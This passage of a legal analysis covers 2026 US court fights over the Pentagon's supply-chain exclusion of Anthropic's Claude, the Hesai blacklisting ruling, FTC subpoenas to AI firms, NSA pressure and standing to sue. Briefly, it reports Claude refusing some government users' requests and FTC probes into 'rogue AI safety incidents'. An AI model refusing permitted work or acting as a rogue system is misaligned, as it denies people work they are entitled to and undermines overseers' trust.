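The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the § 4713 designation on 25 September 2026, so it still stands. Five weeks earlier, a different three-judge panel of the same court had ruled for Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, holding that the Pentagon must show a company its unclassified evidence before blacklisting it. Anthropic made a similar complaint about notice but lost its case.

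### Hesai's right to see the evidence

Every year the Pentagon must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. A listed company may not sell to the Pentagon, and the departments of Homeland Security and Energy may not give it certain contracts, grants or loans. Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars map their surroundings. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued that May. In October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one, with extra grounds and evidence that Hesai had had no chance to see or answer.

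A district judge upheld the new listing, but the appeals court unanimously reversed on 18 August. In the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Bradley Garcia began with the stigma-plus test that Judge Lin also applied. The Pentagon did not dispute that the label hurt Hesai's reputation, but argued that Hesai had lost no legal right because it could not name any particular contract or loan it meant to seek. Garcia answered that Hesai had lost the right to be considered at all. In the case of the Wisconsin police chief who banned a woman from buying alcohol, the Supreme Court likewise had not asked whether she was planning to buy any.

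The Pentagon also argued that national security justified hearing from companies only after listing them, since a forewarned company could spin off assets or hide who owned it. Courts accept such reasons when they fit the facts. The Supreme Court, for example, once let officials seize a yacht without notice because someone could have moved or hidden it. But Hesai is publicly traded and had already been on the list for months, so a second warning would hardly have given it a new reason to conceal anything. To postpone notice, the Pentagon needed a "particularized" explanation of the damage that warning Hesai would do.

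Garcia also did not accept that the error was harmless. The Pentagon objected that Hesai had never explained what evidence it would have submitted or why that evidence would have mattered. Garcia replied that Hesai had also lost the chance to tailor its arguments to the Pentagon's evidence. When an agency completely skips a required procedure, a court should not call the error harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect.

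The court sent Hesai's October 2024 listing back to the Pentagon for a proper procedure but left it in force. By then the Pentagon had published its 2026 list, which again included Hesai and gave reasons, so cancelling the old listing would have achieved little.

### From terrorist groups to companies

Garcia took the rule from two cases about foreign terrorist organizations, which the secretary of state designates. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (NCRI, 2001), two groups challenged their designation as a single organization. The court held that once the secretary had tentatively decided to designate them, she had to tell them so, give them the unclassified material she meant to rely on and let them respond, at least in writing. She had to do all of this before the designation unless she showed a particular need to wait.

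In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (2010), or PMOI, a group had asked the secretary to take it off the list. Although the group had submitted its own evidence, the court ruled in its favour because the group could not see the unclassified evidence against it until the decision was final.

Four years later the court applied the rule to a business deal. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, using the law under which a government committee, CFIUS, screens foreign investment for security risks. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the court held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's action, but the judges held that this covered only his decision,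 not the procedure that led to it. An AI law that shielded blocking orders from review might therefore still allow a due process claim.

Both terrorism cases ended like Hesai's, with the designation still in force. After the 2010 ruling, the secretary took so long to make a new decision that the court set a deadline in 2012. The State Department removed the PMOI from the list shortly before that deadline. A claimant who wins only on procedure may wait years for a new decision, but that decision can favor the claimant.

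### Classified evidence

A company's right to see the evidence does not extend to classified material, which the government may withhold from the company and show privately to the judges. The statute that governs challenges under § 4713 provides for the same arrangement. The company must then rebut accusations it can only guess at. In PMOI, the court noted that it had never decided whether a designation could stand if it depended critically on secret evidence.

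The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has required more of the government. In a 2012 case about an Islamic charity in Oregon, it held that officials should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the classified material. Judges can also avoid the problem by deciding a case without relying on the government's secret evidence, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025).

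AI developers may soon face this, because a future order against a model might rest on the classified benchmark planned under Executive Order 14409. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic relied mainly on Michael's four-page memo, which Anthropic could read and answer after receiving it.

### What § 4713 allows

Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of an agency take "covered procurement actions", such as refusing to contract with a supplier or forbidding contractors to use that supplier on the agency's work. Judge Gregory Katsas explained in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic* opinion that the agency head must first find in writing that the action is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply-chain risk and, as under § 3252, that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

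Section 4713 defines supply-chain risk more broadly than § 3252, which is about adversaries. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design, production, operation or maintenance. The manipulation must serve to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the way the product works or the information on it. Anthropic's case depended largely on whether this definition covers a supplier that openly limits what its product will do.

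The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the agency head decides. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head may temporarily delay the notice but must give it as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency.

Under 41 U.S.C. § 1327, a company challenging the action must go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and no other court may review it. The case therefore starts before appeal judges, who work from the agency's record and hold no trial. Anthropic filed within five days, but a small supplier that first spent a month asking the agency to reconsider would have about 30 days left to file.

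### The refusal of a stay

On 11 March Anthropic asked the court to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. Judges Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson refused on 8 April, less than two weeks after Lin had blocked the parallel designation. In an unsigned order, they called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and said they had found little precedent. They left the merits for later and decided the request on the balance of harms alone.

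The judges saw Anthropic's interests as mainly financial. They thought a prior hearing was valuable to the company only as a way to keep its contracts, and that Anthropic had not shown that the dispute was making it speak less. They were also unsure how much the company stood to lose. Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and he had told employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that Claude was second in the app store. The judges still accepted that some losses would be irreparable, because Anthropic might be unable to recover them from the government even if it won.

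The judges set this against an active military conflict. They reasoned that a stay would force the armed forces to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of critical technology. The supplier had ruled out uses the Pentagon considered essential, and its chief executive had publicly accused the Pentagon of lying. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the military obtains AI in wartime, and ruled for the government.

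The government's side of this balance looks somewhat overstated. The Pentagon was keeping Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it on military work, a contradiction Anthropic had raised in its motion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Lin had also suspended the other designation without requiring the Pentagon to use Claude.

The government had suggested that § 1327 does not let the court grant stays, and the judges did not decide that question. If the government is right, a supplier excluded under the 2018 act cannot get relief from a court before the final ruling. The judges agreed to speed up the case and heard argument on 19 May.

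### Why the majority upheld the exclusion

Katsas wrote the September opinion and Rao joined it. Both had indicated their views at the hearing. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Katsas was ready to set aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a live kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

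Katsas relied heavily on what Anthropic openly does to its models. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow written principles it calls a constitution. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The executive's question about a military operation, which Lin had discounted, had also made the Pentagon doubt whether Claude would work when needed. Press reports in the record linked this episode to Palantir, a defence contractor, and the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode had been a misunderstanding.

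Katsas then applied the statute to these facts. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, he gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". He read "deny" as declining to grant or allow something. On these readings, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates its design so as to deny a function. Katsas was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

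The wording gives this reading some support. Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". It also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the other items do not all require malice.

Anthropic's explanation that it had no back door or remote kill switch had persuaded Lin, but it did little to help the company in the appeals court. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

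Under this definition the majority hardly needed to defer to the Pentagon about whether a risk existed. Lin had looked for evidence that Anthropic might turn to sabotage, but Katsas needed only the fact that Anthropic restricts its models, which the company admits. The same reasoning could apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. The ruling lets an agency treat a safety feature as a security risk when the feature blocks something the agency wants to do.

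The only remaining restraint on the agency is that it must show that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. The majority did defer on this point, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. But a detailed inquiry is always slower than a ban, so an agency could give this reason for almost any exclusion.

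Judges in Washington do not always accept the Pentagon's security assessments. On 7 August Chief Judge James Boasberg of the district court temporarily blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec as a Chinese military company. Ropes & Gray (2026) reported that he found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient. Courts defer much more to officials on forecasts, such as whether a supplier will prove reliable in a future operation, than on claims about a company's existing ties, which a judge can check against documents.

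### Notice after the decision

Hegseth had invoked the urgency exception to skip prior notice. Anthropic argued that nothing was urgent. A 6 March order from the Pentagon's chief information officer partly supports this, because it called for removing Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" but allowed up to 180 days.

The majority held that any violation of the notice requirement was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped, because it had "already mounted a failed challenge". He also rejected the constitutional claim, holding that the need to move quickly justified hearing from the company only after excluding it.

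This is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*. On 19 August, the day after that ruling, Anthropic's lawyers sent the panel a new decision, almost certainly *Hesai*, which they evidently thought might help. One difference between the cases is that Anthropic eventually saw the evidence and answered it before the court ruled, so the judges knew what it would have said and that this had not changed Hegseth's mind. Hesai had no such exchange over the listing it challenged.

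But the terrorism cases require notice beforehand for good reason, since an official who has publicly declared a decision final is less likely to change it than one who is still deciding. The majority's approach also lets an agency skip notice, hear the supplier later, reject its arguments and then tell the court that the omission made no difference. That makes the urgency exception much less of a limit, since an agency may face no consequences for wrongly invoking it.

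### Speech or contract terms

Katsas applied much the same retaliation test as Lin. According to excerpts in Reason, he accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion was a serious sanction, but not that the advocacy had caused the exclusion.

Relying mainly on the sequence of events, Katsas accepted an argument Lin had rejected, that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused its contract terms. Even Amodei's January 2026 article calling for limits on AI weapons had not ended the negotiations. Katsas added that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to stay in a contract it regarded as a security risk.

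Anthropic pointed to the insults in Hegseth's post on X. Katsas thought such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether government action is lawful. He also read the post as mostly about business, since Hegseth had demanded full access to Claude for every lawful purpose and complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson had voted to deny a stay in April, but in September she would have ruled for Anthropic. She concluded that § 4713 did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether the exclusion also violated the First Amendment.

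Henderson's argument began with the words around "manipulate". Judges often interpret a general term at the end of a list by looking at the specific terms before it. In § 4713 those terms include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggest an enemy working in secret. Henderson concluded that "otherwise manipulate" covers other conduct of that sort, meaning "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also concluded from the legislative history that Congress was concerned about "nefarious actors". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

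Henderson also objected that the majority's "sterilized definition" leaves nothing to assess. An agency is supposed to judge how likely someone is to tamper with a product, but under this definition, a supplier that is willing and able to enforce its contractual restrictions presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The agency then only has to find those restrictions unreasonable.

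Henderson pointed out that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". That threat would give the government powerful leverage in an ordinary negotiation. She did not believe Congress meant the act to punish a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

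A practical argument for the majority's reading is that a commander whose software refuses an order during an operation is in the same trouble whether the developer acted from malice or principle. But the Pentagon can see an open restriction in advance and negotiate or buy from someone else. It cannot do that with a hidden flaw, which is a good reason to think Congress created this special power for hidden flaws. Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the act better, although she has to explain why Congress wrote "any person" and used "maliciously" only once. The question is close enough that the full court or the Supreme Court could decide it either way.

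### Why the California and Washington results differ

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under § 3252, because that statute defines risk more narrowly. The difference in wording explains much of why Lin could hold that an open dispute over contract terms is not the work of an adversary, while Katsas could hold that the newer act, § 4713, requires no adversary. Henderson's dissent shows, however, that the wording of § 4713 did not compel this result.

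The two courts also reviewed different government actions. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Washington court reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, including its contractors' military work. That exclusion looks more like a customer leaving a supplier, which makes a business motive easier to believe.

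Anthropic won its argument about notice in California and lost it in Washington, even though the Washington case involved § 4713, which normally requires notice before a decision, and the California case involved § 3252, which does not. The statutes therefore cannot explain the different results, and the same constitutional guarantee of due process applied in both courts. The judges disagreed about whether the Pentagon had to act quickly and whether an earlier hearing could have changed Hegseth's mind.

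The judges also disagreed about speech mostly because they viewed the facts differently. Lin gave most weight to the timing of the sanctions and the officials' words, and Katsas to the Pentagon's earlier tolerance. They also gave incompatible accounts of what would have happened if Anthropic had signed. Lin understood the government to have conceded that the designation would have gone ahead anyway, whereas Katsas found that the refusal to sign was the reason for the designation.

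They also drew opposite conclusions about the evidence of danger. Lin, at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called the government's record "slim", while Katsas found "ample support" for the exclusion. They differed partly because a broad definition takes less evidence to satisfy. The rest of the disagreement concerns new versions of Claude. Lin stressed that the Pentagon decides when to install one, and Katsas stressed that it cannot refuse updates for ever. These points are compatible. The Pentagon has time to test a new version before using it, which weakens the claim of urgency, but in the long run it still depends on whoever trained that version, which supports the claim of risk.

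### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which judges call a rehearing en banc. Its lawyers argued that the case raised questions of exceptional importance and that the panel had departed from earlier decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises four arguments:

- The majority's definition gives the secretary and other agency heads "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.
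- Hegseth justified skipping the notice that Congress required with a single conclusory sentence, and the majority was wrong to call this harmless.
- Circuit precedent requires prior notice unless the government shows a particular need for delay, so Anthropic received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".
- Hegseth's insults, among them "defective altruism", are evidence of retaliation, and the majority wrongly found none.

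The comparison with terrorist groups is probably Anthropic's best argument. One panel of the D.C. Circuit cannot overrule another, so if the majority departed from NCRI and PMOI, only the full court or the Supreme Court can correct it. The government can answer that those cases allow a delay when there is a particular need, and that Anthropic received the evidence and a hearing within weeks. On the definition, it can cite the words "any person" and the risk that a supplier's restrictions could interfere with a military operation. The Pentagon declined to comment on the petition, and by 14 October the government had not publicly responded to it.

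A majority of the court's active judges must vote for a rehearing. Henderson is an active judge, as are two of the three judges who decided *Hesai*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years are modest evidence, since the court denies most rehearing requests. The court had not ruled on Anthropic's petition when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the exclusion remained in force.

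## Which companies can sue: information demands, informal requests and indirect harm

A company that the government names in an exclusion or a block order nearly always has standing to sue, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon. Standing is less certain for a company that has received only a demand for documents or a private request from an official, or that loses money because the government restricted someone else.

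### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

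The formal name for such a subpoena is a civil investigative demand. The FTC must state what conduct it is investigating and which law that conduct may have broken. A recipient that objects negotiates first with the FTC's staff and can then petition the commissioners to withdraw or narrow the demand. If they refuse and the recipient still holds back documents, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. The recipient risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the court's order to comply.

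Recipients rarely win at that stage. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a judge enforces a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. An agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or simply to make sure that it is not.

A company that receives an FTC demand for information must normally wait for the FTC to go to court before it can challenge the demand. In *FTC v. Claire Furnace* (1927), the Supreme Court reasoned that the company suffers no harm until then and can raise all its objections in that case. But the FTC has no duty to enforce a demand, so it can leave one outstanding for years while the company pays legal fees and no court reviews the demand.

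### Going to court first

Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, avoided this rule. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements on X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records. Federal courts blocked both demands as probable retaliation for speech. In May 2025 the FTC sent its own demand without saying what violation it suspected. It sought twenty categories of material, including the group's editorial methods and its communications with similar organisations. Media Matters sued without waiting for enforcement, and in July the commissioners refused to withdraw the demand.

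A district judge blocked the demand in August 2025. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), two of three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend her order. They distinguished *Claire Furnace* because Media Matters was already suffering harm. Partner groups had stopped communicating with it, and it had held back a story about the FTC. The judges inferred a retaliatory motive from the breadth of the demand, the lack of an explanation for it, two years of investigations, and hostile remarks by the FTC's chairman and people around him. But they called the facts "unique" and warned that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". Judge Justin Walker dissented, pointing out that the FTC had sent seventeen such demands in an investigation of advertising boycotts, and that there was no record of any FTC decision-maker mentioning Media Matters beforehand.

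The appeal never produced a ruling on the FTC's motives. A new panel "tore into" the FTC's lawyer on 13 April 2026, according to Dreid's *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (2026). Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand. It said a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. In May, Media Matters announced that the FTC had promised never to send it a similar demand, as described in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission Agrees To Permanently End Administrative Investigation of Nonprofit* (2026).

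The Supreme Court answered part of the question on 29 April in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a religious charity that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion, for 28 categories of documents, some of which would identify donors. He argued that First Choice had no injury until a state court enforced the subpoena. All nine justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a demand for donors' names discourages people from supporting a group "when it is made and for as long as it remains outstanding". The Court held that First Choice could sue but did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

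The law firm King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling a "potentially powerful tool" for recipients of civil investigative demands. An AI company could use only part of the ruling against the FTC. Gorsuch relied partly on a statute that guarantees a federal court to people with constitutional complaints against state officials, which doesn't help a company resisting the FTC because it will get a federal judge anyway. But he also explained that the *Claire Furnace* line of cases concerned claimants who feared only future harm. A company can therefore sue early if the demand is already damaging its constitutional rights, though the expense of gathering documents does not count as such damage.

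Most of what the FTC wants from Anthropic and OpenAI, such as incident files and marketing material, has little to do with their associations or what they publish. The companies would have a better case if the FTC asked for their correspondence with safety campaigners or journalists, who might then stop talking to them. Anthropic could also allege retaliation, since it had been in litigation with the administration all year and had told investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny. But the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI as well, and safety incidents are an ordinary reason for a consumer protection agency to investigate. An early suit by either company would probably fail. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

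### When a request becomes coercion

An official can also restrain a company without issuing any document. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether they all did. The NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). By 8 December, the NSA was disputing such reports and saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

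A company could hardly challenge a request under the APA, because a request has no legal consequences and so is not a final agency action. It could sue under the First Amendment instead if an official had tried to suppress speech by threatening somebody. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, alleging that she had privately told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not say or do something that a reasonable person would understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

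Judges applying this test look at four things:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient;
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

The evidence of coercion in the NSA affair is thin. The companies brought their findings to the government themselves, no public account describes a threat, and the NSA does not license AI companies. However, its director decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409, and VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" after unpublicised NSA scrutiny. A developer that saw the government shut down Fable 5 in June might reasonably take a polite request as a warning.

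It is also unclear how much of this research counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, so pressure not to publish a method would raise a serious constitutional question. Pressure not to run a model on a mathematical problem looks more like a limit on conduct. A claimant that proves coercion may still not receive damages. In 2025, after Vullo's case returned to the appeals court, the judges held that she was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

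Outsiders find it harder to sue over such pressure than the company that received the request. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, alleging that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that none of them had standing. The platforms had started removing such posts before much of the pressure and had their own reasons for doing so. Each claimant had to connect a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to the removal of that claimant's own posts. To get an injunction, the claimant also had to show that this would probably happen again. An academic who wanted to read a laboratory's cryptography results would have the same difficulty proving that government pressure kept them from being published, because a laboratory has good reasons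 of its own to keep a code-breaking method secret.

### Customers, contractors and cloud hosts

A company that loses business because the government restricted another company must show that the restriction caused its loss. *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) made this easier. Fuel producers challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of California rules that required carmakers to sell more electric vehicles. The rules did not bind the producers, but fewer petrol cars meant less demand for petrol. California argued that drivers now wanted electric cars anyway, so cancelling the rules would change nothing. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the producers could sue. Judges may draw "commonsense inferences" about how other businesses will react, so the producers did not need sworn statements from carmakers. Even a small increase in fuel sales would have been a sufficient remedy.

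The cloud hosts and customers of a restricted AI developer are in much the same position as the fuel producers. Four trade associations described these companies' losses to the D.C. Circuit in April 2026, in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude covered anything a contractor used to perform its contract, which could include programs Claude had helped write years before delivery. The Pentagon's order gave contractors 180 days to comply, but the associations said officials were pressing them to do so within days or weeks. Some of the associations' members expected to need at least six months to replace Claude. Cloud companies also did not know whether selling to the military meant they had to stop hosting Claude for everyone else.

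Small suppliers may not know whether they are affected. ACT (2026), an association of small software developers, gave the example of a contractor's programmer who relies on more than 800 open-source packages and cannot tell which ones Claude helped write.

These accounts come from allies of Anthropic, and the associations did not name the affected members or give figures for their losses. Part of the confusion came from Hegseth's post banning all commercial dealings, which Judge Lin had already blocked. The costs of replacing Claude in military work are more persuasive evidence, because the government agreed that contractors had to replace it.

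Financial harm may still not be enough, because a claimant under the APA must also have interests that the relevant statute arguably protects or regulates, and Congress can reserve review for certain parties. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), consumers could not challenge government orders that raised the price of milk, because the statute provided a review procedure for milk dealers but not for consumers. The 2018 procurement act could have a similar effect, because only the D.C. Circuit may hear a challenge and the deadline runs from when "a party is notified". A contractor might argue that a letter from its contracting officer counts as notice. A supplier further down the chain may never get a letter, so it could be injured and still have no court that can hear its claim.

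### Associations, and who benefits from a win

The four associations did not need standing because they filed only as friends of the court. To sue for its members, an association must meet the test in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977). At least one member must have standing to sue alone, the case must relate to the association's purpose, and the court must be able to decide it without the members taking part individually. A request to cancel an order usually meets the last condition, while a claim for each member's lost profits does not. Since *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the association must also identify an injured member, and cannot rely on the likelihood that someone in a large membership was harmed. TechNet would therefore have to persuade at least one contractor to describe its losses in court, and a contractor that depends on the Pentagon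 may not want the attention.

Membership in an association can matter more since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a challenge to the president's order restricting birthright citizenship, which district judges had blocked nationwide. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably have no power to issue an injunction broader than needed to give the claimants complete relief. An injunction won by an association can still cover its members, though judges differ on whether it covers members the association has not identified. The Court left class actions available and did not decide whether the APA lets judges cancel a rule for everyone.

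Sometimes a court cannot help the claimant without also helping other people. The Court gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music. If a judge orders the neighbour to turn it down for one claimant, the whole street gets some quiet. A developer's injunction against a block order would work the same way, since the developer could then serve all its customers. A contractor's suit might achieve much less, perhaps only permission to use the excluded model on its own contracts.

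### One block order and five firms

Suppose an agency orders a developer to take a model offline for a year, and five firms want to sue the agency. The statute authorizing the order permits ordinary APA review and does not limit who may seek it. The developer says it will restore the model the day the order ends.

| Firm | Effect of the order | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Loses all sales of the model | Yes |
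| Cloud host | Loses $2 million a month in fees for running the model | Very likely |
| Legal-software company | Its product, built on the model, stops working | Very likely |
| Defence contractor | Has spent $40,000 replacing that legal software | Probably not |
| Rival developer | Gains customers but fears a similar order | No |

The host and the software company can both rely on *Diamond*, because the developer's promise makes it likely that cancelling the order would restore their income. Their cases would be much weaker if the developer had decided to retire the model anyway.

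The contractor has lost money too, but it has already spent the $40,000, and the APA does not allow damages, so a ruling against the order would not help it. If the replacement instead cost an extra $5,000 every month and the contractor planned to switch back, a ruling could help, and the contractor would have a reasonable claim. A judge might still question a chain of causes that runs through two other companies.

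The rival's fear is too speculative to give it standing. Under *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a future injury must be "certainly impending" or, as later cases put it, there must be a substantial risk that it will occur. The rival could sue once the agency credibly threatened to issue an order against it.

If the software company alone sued and won an injunction, the judge might allow the developer to serve only that company. If the judge vacated the order instead, all five firms would regain access to the model, including the two that could not have sued.

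## Which citizens can sue: TikTok's users and the doctors who challenged a drug approval

People may sue because the government has blocked a service they use, or because it has allowed something dangerous. American courts usually hear people who have lost a service, although they often rule for the government. They dismiss most suits claiming that the government did too little, without deciding whether it broke the law.

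### TikTok's users

In April 2024 Congress made it illegal to distribute or update TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. ByteDance and TikTok challenged the law, and so did two groups of people who made videos for the app.

Some of TikTok's users also challenged the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), though the U.S. Supreme Court observed that it did not regulate them "at all". They argued that a ban would stop them from publishing on a distinct medium, working with the platform of their choice and receiving other people's ideas. The Court had recognised several of these interests before, and it accepted that banning a platform with 170 million American users would burden the users' speech "in a non-trivial way". It did not discuss their standing. TikTok plainly had standing and wanted the same result, and when one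 claimant can sue, a court usually need not ask whether the others can.

All nine justices upheld the law. Eight of them applied "intermediate scrutiny" because the law targeted foreign control of the app, not what people said on it. A law passes this test if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The interest here was keeping Americans' data from the Chinese government. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The Court answered that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions and that China had spent years collecting data on Americans. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was neutral about content but thought it valid whichever test applied.

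The justices ruled a week after hearing argument and stressed that their decision was narrow. Goldman (2025), in *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice*, pointed out that the law itself had shortened the normal review process.

Users did better in 2020, when the administration tried to ban TikTok without a new law. The Commerce Department relied on an economic emergency statute that does not let the president restrict "informational materials". In *Marland v. Trump*, three creators sued in Pennsylvania without the company and won an injunction. The judge accepted that they would lose their audiences and sponsorship under the ban.

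### Users of a blocked AI model

Someone who pays for an AI model and loses it has a similar injury. A person who uses a free version every day probably does too, because the injury need not be financial. Someone who only planned to try the model has a weaker case. Users' standing would matter more than it did in the TikTok case if the developer chose not to sue, as happened with the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5.

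Users could also claim a First Amendment right to receive information, though in *Murthy v. Missouri* the Supreme Court required a concrete connection between listener and speaker. A regular user has some connection to a model, but the Court has not decided whether a model's answers count as speech. The burden may also be smaller than it was for TikTok's users, because a person can often switch to a comparable model the same day, whereas a TikTok creator would have left an audience behind.

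The user's chances on the merits would depend on why the government blocked the model. An order based on foreign ownership would look much like the TikTok law. If the government blocked a model for explaining how to make a weapon, the order would depend on the content of the model's answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that its order is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing mass killing is clearly a compelling interest, but the government would have more trouble defending a block on the entire model, including its use for homework and tax returns, if a filter could stop the dangerous answers. The government might reply that when a model breaks into computers, that is conduct rather than speech.

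An agency also has a weaker claim to deference on speech than Congress had in the TikTok case, where officials had negotiated with the company for years. But under the 2024 law at issue in that case, Congress has already let the president designate other apps controlled by a foreign adversary if they let people create and share content, have more than a million monthly users and pose a significant security threat. A Chinese chatbot that lets people share their conversations might qualify.

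### The doctors and the abortion drug

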